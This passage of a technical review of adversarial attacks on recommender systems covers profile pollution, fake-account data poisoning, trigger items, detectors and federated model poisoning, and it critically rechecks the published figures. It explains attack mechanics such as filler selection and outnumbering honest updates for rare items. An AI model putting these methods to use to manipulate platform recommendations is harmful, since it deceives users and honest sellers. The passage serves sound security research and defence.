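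The difference arises partly because popular items already rank higher before the attack. The extraction stage probably adds to it. A rare item gets into the synthetic histories only as a random starting point or if the victim recommends it. On Beauty, 5,000 starting points cover at most 9 percent of the 54,542 products, whereas on MovieLens-1M there are more starting points than films. An item that never appears on a recommendation list enters the surrogate's training mostly as one of the random items that should score low, so the surrogate learns little about which histories lead to it.

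The search also needs real items near the vector it computes. In a follow-up paper, *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders*, Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2022) suggest that popular items are easier to promote because they have more neighbours, which gives the attacker more items to choose from. Neither paper tests this explanation separately.

None of this explains why tail items did as well as middle ones for SASRec on Beauty. The SASRec surrogate copied its victim less closely than the NARM surrogate did, sharing 3.6 of ten products with it rather than 4.3, yet the NARM attack didn't help tail items at all. The difference more likely lies in how SASRec responds to the last few clicks, but the experiments don't isolate the cause. The amount of data per item doesn't explain the pattern either. Steam has about 330 interactions per game and MovieLens-1M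 about 290 per film, yet tail games barely moved. The attacker had only two added items on Steam, compared with ten on MovieLens, and the data may also be spread less evenly across games.

It is unclear whether any two added clicks could have raised the tail items that stayed at zero. Yue and colleagues also repeated the attack using the victim model itself in place of the surrogate. For NARM, the surrogate achieved 94.8 percent of the direct attack's result on MovieLens-1M, but only 66.2 percent on Steam and 55.6 percent on Beauty. Using an imperfect copy therefore weakened the attack considerably on the two sparser datasets. They don't split this comparison by popularity, so some rare targets may have been reachable with a better surrogate.

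### A top ten out of 101 items

To save time, Yue and colleagues rank each item under test against 100 random items drawn for each user, so "top ten" in the table means the top ten of 101, not of the whole catalogue. They describe this procedure for their evaluation in general, and the scores before the attack are consistent with it. Beauty has about 10,900 head items. If the whole catalogue competed for the ten places, those items could not average an NDCG@10 above 0.0004, but the reported averages are around 0.25.

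Ranking the target against only a sample of products inflates its score, because most of the items ahead of it are missing. The next table shows the average score an item would get if it held the same place among all 54,542 products for every user.

| Place in the whole catalogue | Real HR@10 | HR@10 against 100 sampled items | Real NDCG@10 | NDCG@10 against 100 sampled items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
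| 10th | 1 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| 100th | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 1,000th | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 5,000th | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.18 |

If a product ranks 1,000th, a random sample of 100 other products will contain, on average, fewer than two that rank above it. The score of 0.557 for tail items on Beauty is about what a product would get if it ranked 1,150th for every user, where no shopper would see it, or if it ranked first for a little over half the users and far down for the rest. The seller would gain nothing in the first case and a great deal in the second, but the published score would be about the same in both.

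The problem is smaller on MovieLens-1M, which has only 3,416 films. Head films scored 0.987, which is possible only if the target was in the real top ten for at least about 85 percent of users. The tail films' score of 0.701 is much weaker evidence of success, because a film ranked about 40th for every user would get the same score and wouldn't appear on a site that shows ten films.

The failures are more certain than the successes because removing competitors can only improve an item's rank. A tail game that never reaches the top ten among 101 items cannot be in the top ten among all 13,046, so the result for BERT4Rec on Steam holds for the full catalogue. The evidence that rare items can be promoted on Beauty is weak until someone ranks them against every product.

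### Later attacks on rare targets

Papers published since then claim that their attacks do better on unpopular items. Two of these attacks change the histories before the recommender trains on them, so this report counts them as data poisoning, although the papers call them profile pollution.

*Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who has the training data, the model and its training loss, and who can add one or two items to every user's history. Retraining the model to test each possible addition would take far too long, so the method, INFAttack, uses an influence function, which estimates from the trained model's first and second derivatives how its parameters would shift if one training history changed. INFAttack tries every catalogue item and keeps the one with the largest estimated effect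 on the target.

Du and colleagues drew 15 random targets for their main results, then five at random from each of the head, middle and tail, using the same 20 percent cut-offs as before. Their figures for tail items hardly support their claim that INFAttack works at every level of popularity. With SASRec on Beauty, NDCG@10 rose from 0.246 to 0.998 for head items and from 0.007 to 0.011 for tail items. The tail figure stayed at or below 0.014 in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and reached 0.121 in the other, SASRec on MovieLens-1M.

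For the three models and three datasets that both papers cover, 26 of the 27 scores that Du and colleagues report before the attack match those of Yue and colleagues to three decimals. Newly sampled targets would be very unlikely to produce this match by chance, especially on Beauty, where Du and colleagues list 12,101 products instead of 54,542. The gains they measured are therefore less certain than the table suggests.

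*Potent but Stealthy* (Su, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest results for rare items. Its attack, CREAT, alters up to 10 percent of the training histories by replacing an item or two with the target. A small neural network learns where to make the replacements through reinforcement learning, by trying positions and receiving rewards. The reward is higher when the target is placed among items unlike it, so that the recommender learns to connect the target with many different tastes. Another reward keeps the altered histories statistically close to the originals. The attacker needs the model or a good surrogate, and Su and colleagues cite extraction as a way to get a surrogate.

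The table shows HR@10 after the attack. "Replace" is the substitution attack from the 2022 paper, adapted to the same conditions. Without an attack, tail items scored zero in every row.

| Dataset | Model | Medium, Replace | Medium, CREAT | Tail, Replace | Tail, CREAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | NARM | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.004 | 0.045 |
| MovieLens-1M | BERT4Rec | 0.094 | 0.149 | 0.000 | 0.071 |
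| Beauty | NARM | 0.061 | 0.150 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Beauty | BERT4Rec | 0.000 | 0.260 | 0.000 | 0.200 |
| MovieLens-20M | NARM | 0.191 | 0.304 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| MovieLens-20M | BERT4Rec | 0.087 | 0.263 | 0.000 | 0.150 |

If these figures hold up, several rare targets that looked out of reach were too hard only for the older method. Su and colleagues argue that this matters because real attackers usually want exposure for unpopular items. But they don't explain how they chose their targets or defined the groups. Their headline results are the same as their results for medium items, so only the breakdown shows how the attack performs on rare items.

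The paper's results are also inconsistent. For NARM on MovieLens-1M, CREAT has a hit ratio of 0.143 in the main results but 0.016 in the table that tests its separate components, for what appears to be the same complete attack. On Beauty, the main result is the lower one, at 0.150 compared with 0.563 in the component test. The sizes of these effects are doubtful until someone repeats the experiment.

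*A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to the original setting, in which the attacker queries a trained model and adds items to a user's history. It improves the surrogate model by giving more weight to the top of each list. For NARM on MovieLens-1M, the surrogate and victim models rank the same film first for 60.1 percent of users, up from 57.1 percent.

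Zhang and colleagues also change how the attacker picks the added items. Their method favours items that help the target according to the surrogate and that people who chose the target often chose too, which should make the added items look more natural. Unlike the 2021 attack, it needs records of past behaviour to identify which items go together. Rare targets have few such records, so this part of the method probably helps them least. Zhang and colleagues give no rule for choosing targets and no results by popularity. They report a gain of about 2.4 percent in the target's hit rate over the best earlier method on MovieLens-1M. Their evidence that the histories look natural is one user's list of films, in which their attack added the target twice and the older attack added it three times.

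### Training a model to resist polluted histories

The 2022 paper by Yue and colleagues starts with a stronger attacker than the 2021 paper's, one who knows the model's parameters. The attacker replaces the items in a user's history where a change would most affect the target's score. To stay inconspicuous, the attacker may replace only two films on MovieLens-1M and one item on the other datasets, and each replacement's vector must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original's.

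The main defence is adversarial training, on altered histories instead of altered images. An item can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can, so the defender mixes items in the model's input. For example, an item's vector can be replaced with a weighted average of 90 percent its own vector and 10 percent another item's. For half the items in each history, the defender adjusts the proportions three times in the direction that most increases the model's error. After each adjustment, the defender sets negative proportions to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. The model then learns to predict the right next item from both the clean and the altered history.

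A defence that takes less computation replaces items with random mixtures of their neighbours instead of searching for the worst mixture. It draws the proportions from a Dirichlet distribution. Across five datasets and four models, adversarial training gave the best result in 30 of 40 comparisons. It had little effect on accuracy on clean histories. Average NDCG@10 fell from 0.601 to 0.576 on NARM and from 0.602 to 0.593 on Locker, a relative of BERT4Rec, and rose very slightly on the other two models.

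Yue and colleagues tested this defence on 15 targets across the top, middle and bottom thirds of each catalogue by popularity, so their bottom group is broader than the tail in the 2021 paper. The table gives the attack's gain in NDCG@10 without and with adversarial training, averaged over the four models.

| Dataset | Popular third | Middle third | Bottom third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 0.178 → 0.126 | 0.087 → 0.041 | 0.067 → 0.021 |
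| MovieLens-1M | 0.409 → 0.318 | 0.057 → 0.037 | 0.057 → 0.022 |
| MovieLens-20M | 0.081 → 0.066 | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.004 → 0.001 |
| LastFM | 0.105 → 0.058 | 0.058 → 0.015 | 0.053 → 0.010 |
| Steam | 0.138 → 0.110 | 0.041 → 0.010 | 0.023 → 0.004 |

The defence helped least for popular targets, where the attack was strongest. On average, it cut their gain by 27.0 percent, compared with 58.2 percent for middle targets and 73.8 percent for the bottom third. On four of the five datasets, a popular item on a defended model still gained more than a bottom-third item on an undefended one, and on LastFM the two gains were nearly equal. This defence would therefore help a platform more against obscure sellers than against an established brand trying to stay on top.

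These results concern an attacker who swaps one or two items for similar ones. The 2021 attacker adds up to ten items, which need not resemble any in the history, and the 2022 paper does not test the defence against that attack. Su and colleagues report that adversarial training lowered CREAT's hit ratio by 27 percent on NARM and 26 percent on BERT4Rec, and the substitution attack's by 39 and 51 percent. They don't name the dataset, and the undefended scores implied by those percentages don't match any of their main results. They also don't split the figures by popularity, so it is unclear whether the defence still protects against an attack that can promote rare items.

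## Random and unpopular items promoted through fake accounts

An attacker without access to other people's accounts can still use data poisoning. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021), Huang, Mu and colleagues tested it on two sets of target items, one random and one unpopular. The unpopular items gained far more in relative terms, largely because almost nobody saw them before the attack.

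### How the attacker fills in the fake profiles

The attacked model is NeuMF, a recommender that combines the standard dot product with a small neural network. Each fake account gives the target the top rating and rates up to 30 other items, called fillers. The attacker's main decision is which fillers to use, because they determine which real users' tastes the model links to the target.

The attacker wants the highest possible HR@10, but a hit ratio changes only when the target enters or leaves somebody's list, so it gives a gradient method nothing to follow. Huang and colleagues replace it with a smoother loss. For every real user who has not rated the target, they compute

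max(log(score of the last item on the list) − log(score of the target), −κ)

and add up the results. If the tenth item scores 0.3 and the target 0.1, the loss is log 3, or about 1.1. It reaches zero when the two scores are equal. With κ = 1, as in the experiments, it keeps falling until the target scores about 2.7 times as much as the tenth item, which leaves a margin in case the real system differs from the attacker's copy.

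To avoid retraining a neural network after every small change to every fake profile, which would take too long, the attacker trains a surrogate, the "poison model", with the victim's architecture and data. After ordinary training, the attacker continues with an extra loss term that favours the target, so the surrogate comes to resemble a victim model after a successful attack. The attacker then uses the surrogate to predict the fake user's ratings and picks the items with the highest predictions as fillers. Because a recommender learns to reproduce the ratings in its training data, the surrogate's predictions are a reasonable guess at ratings that would help make the victim model resemble the surrogate.

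The attacker adds the finished profile to the data and builds the next one the same way. Each time the attacker uses an item as a filler, the chance of picking it again shrinks by a set factor, which connects the target with more of the catalogue.

In the main experiments the attacker knows all the ratings, the architecture and the training settings, but the attack doesn't need much of this information. With only 30 percent of the ratings in MovieLens-1M, the hit ratio for random targets was 0.0092, compared with 0.0099 with all of them. Sites such as Amazon and Yelp publish ratings, so an attacker could collect that much with a crawler. The attack depends more on the fake accounts giving the target the top rating. When they no longer rated it by default, the hit ratio on the smaller MovieLens-100K fell from 0.0151 to 0.0064, and simpler attacks stopped working altogether.

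### Two sets of ten targets

The researchers drew the random targets uniformly from the whole catalogue. They drew the unpopular targets at random from items with fewer than 6 ratings on MovieLens-100K, fewer than 10 on MovieLens-1M and fewer than 12 on Last.fm, a music dataset. They had already removed artists with fewer than ten ratings from Last.fm, so its unpopular targets had ten or eleven ratings. Each set had ten targets, except on MovieLens-1M, where each had five.

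The random targets were also fairly obscure. When each list contains ten of the catalogue's 1,594 artists, the average artist's hit ratio is 10/1,594, or 0.0063, but the ten random artists averaged only 0.0024.

The table shows HR@10 by attack size, which is the number of fake accounts as a share of real users.

| Dataset | Targets | No attack | 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
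| MovieLens-100K | Random | 0.0025 | 0.0034 | 0.0046 | 0.0100 | 0.0151 |
| MovieLens-100K | Unpopular | 0 | 0.0007 | 0.0019 | 0.0111 | 0.0206 |
| Last.fm | Random | 0.0024 | 0.0047 | 0.0068 | 0.0144 | 0.0243 |
| Last.fm | Unpopular | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 0.0026 | 0.0086 | 0.0161 |

On MovieLens-1M, an attack size of 5 percent raised random targets from 0.0017 to 0.0099 and unpopular ones from 0 to 0.0060.

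Huang and colleagues also count how many of the ten targets gained at all. With 0.5 percent fake accounts, nine out of ten did in each of the four rows. With 1 percent, every target did except one random film. This count is a weak measure of the attack's strength because it includes any rise, however small. On MovieLens-100K, unpopular films gained an average of less than one user out of 943 at the smallest attack size. At 5 percent, even an attack that picks its fillers at random promoted every target.

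Unpopular items are easy to promote partly because they have few real ratings. An unpopular film on MovieLens-100K had at most five. An attack size of 5 percent adds 47 fake ratings, which brings the film close to the average of 59 ratings per film.

### What a 52.6-fold rise amounts to

With 5 percent fake accounts on Last.fm, the attack made unpopular items reach about 52.6 times more users and random items 9.1 times more, according to the paper's introduction. The dataset has 701 real users.

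| Targets | Users before | Users after | Extra users | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7 | 17.0 | 15.4 | 9.1 times |
| Unpopular | 0.2 | 11.3 | 11.1 | 52.6 times |

The unpopular artists had the larger multiple but gained about four fewer listeners. The attacker needed 35 fake accounts to reach those 11 people, or about three accounts per listener.

Dividing by a number close to zero also makes the multiple unstable. A starting value of 0.0003, rounded to four decimals, could be anything from 0.00025 to 0.00035, which puts the rise between 45 and 63 times. When the researchers tested the same fake profiles on a NeuMF model with a different number of layers, the hit ratio went from 0.0001 to 0.0184, a 183-fold rise, although the absolute gain was only slightly larger than before. On both MovieLens datasets, the unpopular films started at zero, so no multiple can be calculated.

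Huang and colleagues suggest that the difference also arises because unpopular items have fewer related items, which tend to rise with the target and compete with it for the same places. This may help to explain the MovieLens-100K results, where unpopular films overtook random ones at 3 and 5 percent. On Last.fm and MovieLens-1M, random targets gained more users, so the unpopular items' low starting point is enough to explain their larger multiple. Comparing the extra users with the cost of the accounts would tell a seller more than the multiple does.

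### Promoting an easier item first

On a platform with a million users, 5 percent means 50,000 fake accounts. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) limits the attacker to at most 0.1 percent. The attacker picks a second item, the trigger, that is easier to promote to the intended users, and puts it in the same fake profiles as the target. A recommender that learns which items people choose together will then link the two, so raising the trigger's ranking also helps the target. The trigger affects the model during training and, unlike triggers that act at recommendation time, need not appear in a real user's history.

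To choose the trigger, the attacker trains a surrogate and tries out each candidate item i with one step of a poisoning attack:

gain(i) = attack loss before the step − attack loss after the step.

The item with the largest gain becomes the trigger. This rule favours items that respond quickly to an attack, which may not be the ones users already like most. Replacing it with a rule that picks the item the target group ranks highest relative to everyone else cut the hit ratio on one recommender from 0.0114 to 0.0053. Testing all 20,679 books in an Amazon dataset took about three and a half hours. A search limited to 500 candidates took eight minutes and kept 95.5 percent of the effect.

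The attacker then adjusts the fake profiles to lower a weighted sum of two losses, one for the target and one for the trigger. The attacker needs some data from the platform or a closely related one, but not the recommender's architecture or parameters. In the experiments, the attacker used half of the dataset to plan the attack. Mao and colleagues warn that data from an unrelated platform may not work as well.

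The next table shows HR@20 on the Amazon books data for a group of readers with similar tastes. The direct attack is Tang and colleagues' method. WRMF, a form of matrix factorization, is also the model the attacker uses as the surrogate. The other two recommenders are neural networks.

| Recommender | Direct, 0.1% | IndirectAD, 0.1% | Direct, 0.05% | IndirectAD, 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 0 | 0.0114 | 0 | 0.0038 |
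| ItemAE | 0 | 0.0076 | 0 | 0.0010 |
| Mult-VAE | 0.0010 | 0.0076 | 0 | 0.0048 |

These percentages correspond to ten and five fake accounts. The unrounded hit ratios are all whole multiples of 1/1,050, which is consistent with a group of 1,050 readers. If the group was that size, ten accounts got the target recommended to 12, 8 and 8 readers, and five accounts got it recommended to 4, 1 and 5. Each account was much more effective than on Last.fm, though a hit here means a place in the top 20 instead of the top 10.

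Most of the group still would not see the book. In a related test with WRMF, about 1 percent of the intended readers had the target in their top 20, but its average rank was around 19,650 out of 20,679.

Some of the other evidence for IndirectAD is weaker. On MovieLens-1M, 0.05 percent means a single fake account. It raised HR@20 by 0.002 to 0.004, less than the 0.006 difference in the unattacked Mult-VAE's hit ratio between two sets of results. IndirectAD's advantage over the direct attack also varies. For a random group of readers and WRMF, the direct attack's hit ratio is zero in one table. In another, which appears to use the same conditions and includes error margins, it is 0.0031 with ten accounts, compared with 0.0074 for IndirectAD. With five accounts, the two are nearly equal, at 0.0015 and 0.0019.

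### Popularity in the catalogue and in the target group

Mao and colleagues sort items by clicks into the head (the top 5 percent), the upper torso (the next 20 percent), the lower torso (the next 25 percent) and the tail (the bottom half). Their main results use upper-torso targets, which are more popular than three quarters of the catalogue, so they provide little evidence about obscure products.

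For ItemAE at a poisoning ratio of 0.1 percent, IndirectAD raised HR@20 from 0.0054 to 0.0093 for head items and from 0 to 0.0028 for upper-torso items. As on Last.fm, the better-known items gained more users, though their relative gain of 73 percent was smaller. Mao and colleagues report that at a ratio of 0.05 percent, IndirectAD promoted items from all four groups, including tail items that the direct attack could not promote.

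The hit ratios did not fall steadily from popular (head) to unpopular (tail) items. The researchers attribute this to measuring popularity by clicks from all users but the hit ratio only within the target group. For example, a beekeeping book might be unpopular in the shop as a whole but well known among gardeners, which would make it easy for an attacker to promote to them.

This explanation fits a group with shared tastes better than a random group, because an item should be about as popular in a random group as it is overall. The upper-torso figures match those for a random third of users, so something else may have contributed. The books averaged only 8.3 interactions each, after the researchers removed books with fewer than five. Many tail and lower-torso books probably differed by just a few readers. Ten fake accounts are a tiny share of the platform's users, but they would triple the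 readership of a book with five readers.

### Looking for the fake accounts

Huang and colleagues tested a detector that looks for unusual rating patterns, using measures such as how far a user's ratings lie from each item's average. They trained a classifier on 300 real users and 300 fake ones from the attack being tested, which favours the defender. A second stage finds items with many top ratings from suspicious users, treats those items as targets and removes the suspicious users who gave those ratings.

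The detector missed less than 6 percent of the fake accounts in the simpler attacks, but 23 to 38 percent in the poison-model attack, depending on the attack size. At an attack size of 5 percent, it caught 36 of the 47 fake accounts but also removed about 120 of the 943 real users. The target's hit ratio fell from 0.0151 to 0.0067, still well above the 0.0025 it had without an attack.

This test used only random targets on MovieLens-100K, so it doesn't show whether unpopular targets make fake accounts easier to find. Based on the formulas, the answer seems to depend on the number of fake accounts. One feature divides the gap between a user's rating and the item's average by the item's number of ratings. Suppose a rare film has five real ratings and a popular one has 200, both averaging three stars, and the detector includes the fake ratings in its averages. With five fake top ratings, the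 rare film adds 0.1 to each fake account's total and the popular film adds about 0.01, so the attack on the rare film stands out more. With 47, the rare film's average is close to five stars, and its contribution drops to 0.004, below the popular film's 0.007.

The detector can't work on Last.fm, because users there tag artists instead of giving them star ratings. The 52.6-fold rise therefore comes from a dataset on which nobody tried to detect the fake accounts.

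For IndirectAD, Mao and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake profile as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. An existing detector, Catch the Black Sheep, scored at most 0.22, which means it consistently rated fake profiles as less suspicious than real ones. An operator who noticed this could reverse the scores and get an AUC of at least 0.78.

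They also built a detector based on how often the items in a profile occur together across the platform. Its AUC was 0.72 at a poisoning ratio of 0.1 percent. When only 30 percent of the fake profiles contained both the trigger and the target, the AUC fell to 0.61 and the hit ratio fell from 0.0074 to 0.0040. With an AUC of 0.72, on average 28 percent of the real profiles would look more suspicious than a fake one, so the detector is of little practical use on a platform with ten fake accounts and thousands of real ones.

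The researchers recommend watching for sudden changes in which items occur together, especially for less popular items, though they don't compare detection across popularity groups. One measure they mention is lift, the number of users who chose both items divided by the number expected by chance. Suppose 50 of about 22,000 real users chose the trigger, 5 chose the target and none chose both. Ten fake accounts with both items would produce a lift of about 240. If 200 real users had chosen the target, the lift would be only about 17. Rare targets are more conspicuous on this measure, but so are harmless coincidences, since even without fake accounts, one real user who chose both items would produce a lift of almost 90.

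### Looking for the target item

A defender can also look for the item that the fake accounts are promoting. *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents such a defence for recommenders that treat users and items as a network. Many of these models now use contrastive learning, which compares two slightly altered versions of the network during training. It adjusts the vectors that represent users and items so that the two vectors for the same user or item stay close together and those for different ones move apart.

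Contrastive learning helps both rare items and attackers. In LightGCN, a standard network model, popular items and active users cluster in the middle of the vector space, and rare items sit at the edge. Contrastive learning spreads users and items more evenly, which puts rare items nearer to more users. When Wang and colleagues used the same simple method to attack LightGCN and several contrastive models, the target items gained more on the contrastive models.

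They explain this with the singular values of the matrix of vectors, which measure how much of the variation lies in each direction. They prove that the contrastive loss stays below

N × (largest product) − (sum of all products) + N log N,

where N is the number of users and items, and each product multiplies matching singular values from the two versions. Lowering this bound means shrinking the strongest direction relative to the others, so the vectors spread out. The proof assumes that both versions have the same singular vectors, and a model can lower its loss without lowering the bound. The measured singular values are better evidence. On all three datasets, they fell off more gradually with contrastive learning than without it.

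The defence, SIM, approximates every item's vector using only a few of the strongest directions and measures how much information is lost. Most items follow common patterns and lose little, but a target loses more because the fake accounts connect it with users who have little in common. SIM flags items whose loss exceeds the average by a set number of standard deviations. During further training, it pushes each flagged item away from the users nearest to it.

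The experiments used ten targets per dataset, drawn from the least popular 80 percent of items, a much broader group than the rarely rated films in the 2021 paper. The attacker knew the model and controlled fake accounts equal in number to 1 percent of real users. The table shows results for XSimGCL, a contrastive model, under the researchers' own attack, CLeaR, which spreads the vectors even further while raising the targets' ranks. Recall@50 is the share of a user's hidden real choices that appear in the top 50 recommendations.

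| Dataset | HR@50, no defence | HR@50, SIM | Recall@50, no defence | Recall@50, SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DouBan (films) | 0.0036 | 0.0000 | 0.147 | 0.149 |
| Gowalla (venues) | 0.0015 | 0.0003 | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Epinions (products) | 0.0164 | 0.0144 | 0.239 | 0.241 |

Wang and colleagues describe the reduction on DouBan and Gowalla as at least tenfold, but it was often smaller on Gowalla, where one model's hit ratio fell by only a tenth under the simplest attack. GraphRfi, an older defence that looks for fake users, came close to SIM under the table's conditions, with hit ratios of 0.0003 on DouBan, 0.0005 on Gowalla and 0.0148 on Epinions.

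SIM was least effective on Epinions, where the attack was strongest. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sparse data, since pushing an item away from its nearest users can break the few genuine links it has. Another of their tests supports this explanation. Deleting every flagged item, rather than pushing it away from users, reduced the targets' hit ratio to zero on all three datasets, so SIM had detected the targets on Epinions too. SIM also flagged many items that weren't targets, and deleting them lowered recall on DouBan from 0.149 to 0.129.

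All the targets were relatively unpopular, so the experiments didn't test whether SIM can find a popular one. Popular targets might be harder to find, because their many genuine ratings would reduce the influence of the fake ones on their vectors. Also, none of the six attacks was designed to keep the target's vector close to the common patterns, which an attacker who knew about SIM would have reason to do.

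## Rare items as targets in federated recommenders

In a federated recommender, each person's rating history stays on their own device, so the platform can't check it for odd ratings. The device trains on that history and sends the server only proposed changes to a shared model. *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker with enough fake users can exploit this to put an item that almost nobody had seen before into most people's top ten recommendations.

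Added clicks often failed to promote rare items in sequential recommenders, but rarity may help the attacker in a federated system, because few honest users send updates for those items that could offset the false ones.

### How the shared model learns

The server holds the item vectors and, if the recommender uses a neural network to compute scores, the weights of that network. Each user's vector stays on the user's device. Training proceeds in rounds:

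1. The server picks some users at random and sends them the current shared model.
2. Each device compares the model's predictions with the user's history and computes gradients, which show how to change the vectors to reduce the error.
3. The device adjusts the user's vector and uploads the gradients for the shared parts.
4. The server adds up the gradients it received for each item and moves the item's vector accordingly.

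A device trains on the items its user chose and, in these experiments, on an equal number drawn at random from those the user did not choose.

An attacker who controls fake users can upload arbitrary model updates that aren't computed from any clicks. Researchers call this model poisoning because the attacker tampers with the updates rather than the data. The attacker sees the item vectors whenever the server picks one of the fake users, but never sees an honest user's vector, history or gradients, and has no data on item popularity. Zhang and colleagues describe their attack, PIECK, as model-agnostic, meaning it works on both dot-product models and neural networks. The attacker still has to know the model's structure and learning rate, as every participating device does.

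### Finding popular items and using their vectors

PIECK begins by working out which items are popular. Many users pull on a popular item's vector, so it moves further in each round and takes longer to settle than the vector of a rare item. The attacker measures the distance each vector moved between two rounds,

movement of item j = ‖v(j) now − v(j) one round earlier‖,

adds up two such measurements, and takes the items that moved most. On MovieLens-100K, a few unpopular films were among the 50 fastest-moving in rounds 4 and 8, but they had largely gone by round 20. Other attacks get this information differently. According to Yan, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Spattack*, one earlier method assumes that the attacker already knows each item's popularity, and another treats items far from the average item vector as popular.

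The attacker can then use the popular items in two ways. The first, PIECK-IPE, raises the cosine similarity between the target's vector and that of each popular item, with more weight on the most popular ones. The reasoning is that a recommender gives high scores to anything that resembles a best seller. The vectors of popular items can point in opposite directions, as those of a hit comedy and a hit horror film might, so the attack averages separately over those that point broadly the same way as the target's and those that point the other way. On MovieLens-100K, the target reached 87 percent of users with this split and 71 percent without it.

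The second, PIECK-UEA, uses the popular items as stand-ins for the hidden users. Training pulls the vectors of users and the items they choose towards each other, and the ten items PIECK identified on MovieLens-100K had between them reached 98 percent of users. The attacker pretends that each popular item's vector belongs to a user and lowers

attack loss = −average of log(target's predicted score for each pretend user).

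Suppose two popular films have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the target is at (−0.2, 0.1). The target's scores against them, computed as dot products, are −0.2 and −0.1. If the attacker moves the target by the average of the two popular vectors, to (0.7, 0.4), the scores rise to 0.7 and 0.8. The target's scores for real users whose vectors are similar to those of the two films will then rise too.

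### When false updates outnumber honest ones

Most defences for federated learning assume that honest updates are the majority. The server can then discard outliers or replace the sum of the updates with their median. This works when every device updates every part of the model, but in a recommender, a device sends meaningful updates only for the items in its own training data.

Suppose the server picks 100 users, of whom 5 are malicious. If 57 honest users have a popular film in their training data, the attacker sends 5 of the film's 62 updates, or 8 percent. If only 2 honest users have a rare film, the attacker sends 5 of 7, or 71 percent. Suppose the honest users' updates would change one number in the rare film's vector by −0.1 and −0.2, while the attacker's five updates would each change it by +0.8. Averaging all seven gives a change of about 0.53. Two defences make the attack stronger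 in this example. Taking the median gives 0.8, the attacker's full value, and dropping the highest and lowest values before averaging gives 0.62.

In general, if m is the malicious share of users and p(j) is the chance that an honest user's training data includes item j,

false share of updates for j = m / (m + (1 − m) × p(j)).

False updates are the majority when p(j) is below m/(1 − m), which is about 5.3 percent if one user in twenty is malicious.

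Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective*, reach the same conclusion from data on Steam games. If 5 percent of users are malicious, they can send up to 197 false updates for any game, and 97 percent of the games have fewer than 200 interactions. Their attacker only wants to ruin the recommendations, so their experiments don't measure promotion. They also explain why the server can't count users who send no update for an item as sending an update of zero. Those users are the majority for most items, so the median would be close to zero and the model would learn little about the item from anyone.

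Each user's training data includes random items, so honest users send updates for some items they never chose, which complicates the argument. The table shows the formula's results for an item that no honest user has chosen when 5 percent of users are malicious, assuming for simplicity that everyone has a history of average length.

| Dataset | Users | Items | Average history | False share of updates |
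|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 943 | 1,682 | 106 | 44% |
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 3,706 | 166 | 53% |
| Amazon Digital Music | 16,566 | 11,797 | 10 | 98% |

On Amazon, the attacker outnumbers honest users for almost any item. To prevent this, an item would need to be in the training data of about 870 honest users. On MovieLens-100K, honest updates are a slight majority even for a film nobody has chosen. For a film with the average 59 ratings, false updates make up only about 30 percent of the total.

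### Exposure before and after the attack

Zhang and colleagues describe the typical target as "an extremely cold item", but they didn't test the rarest items. In the main experiments, they promoted one target drawn at random from what they call the uninteracted items. They chose at random for fairness, noting that earlier attacks had focused on the least popular items, for which the server receives fewer honest gradients. Most items in these catalogues are fairly obscure, so a randomly drawn target will usually be unpopular. But the experiments don't compare targets by popularity, so the claim that rare items are easier to promote rests on the argument that the server receives fewer honest gradients for them.

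The table shows exposure, which is the target's HR@10 among honest users who had not already used it. Five percent of users were malicious, and the server had no defence.

| Dataset | Model | No attack | PIECK-IPE | PIECK-UEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | Dot product | 0.2% | 87.5% | 93.4% |
| MovieLens-1M | Dot product | 0.0% | 90.5% | 98.0% |
| Amazon | Dot product | 0.1% | 50.2% | 72.1% |
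| All three | Neural network | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |

These effects are far larger than those of fake ratings in ordinary recommenders, where adding 5 percent fake accounts to MovieLens-100K put a randomly chosen film in the top ten for 1.5 percent of users. An attacker who uploads gradients can change the target's vector directly, whereas fake ratings change it only through training.

Recommendation accuracy hardly changed. On MovieLens-1M, HR@10 for items that users had actually chosen fell from 61.3 to 61.0 percent under PIECK-UEA. PIECK-IPE lost more of its effect as training went on. The researchers attribute this to the model becoming more personalized, so that even the most popular items no longer suit everyone.

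On the dot-product models, PIECK also did better than four earlier attacks, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers ran two of those attacks without the popularity figures or partial user histories they were designed to use. On the neural network, three of the four also reached 100 percent.

Yan and colleagues repeated both versions of PIECK on a neural network with far fewer malicious users. On MovieLens-100K, with 0.2 percent malicious users (about two accounts), PIECK-UEA still reached 79 percent of users outside a small group that the paper measures separately. On MovieLens-1M, it reached all users outside that group with 0.1 percent malicious users. On Steam it reached only 4 percent, and PIECK-IPE stayed below 1 percent on all three datasets. On MovieLens-100K, the attacker sent only a few percent of the updates for any film. An attacker therefore doesn't need to send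 most of the updates when the server just adds them up, but may need to when the server filters them.

It is unclear how well either version works on sequential recommenders, which predict the next item from recent clicks. *DARTS* (2025) reports that existing targeted attacks had only limited effect on federated sequential recommenders.

### Six existing defences

Zhang and colleagues tested six safer ways of combining updates and their own defence. They published results only for MovieLens-100K but report similar trends on the other datasets. Accuracy is again HR@10 for users' real choices, measured under the PIECK-UEA attack.

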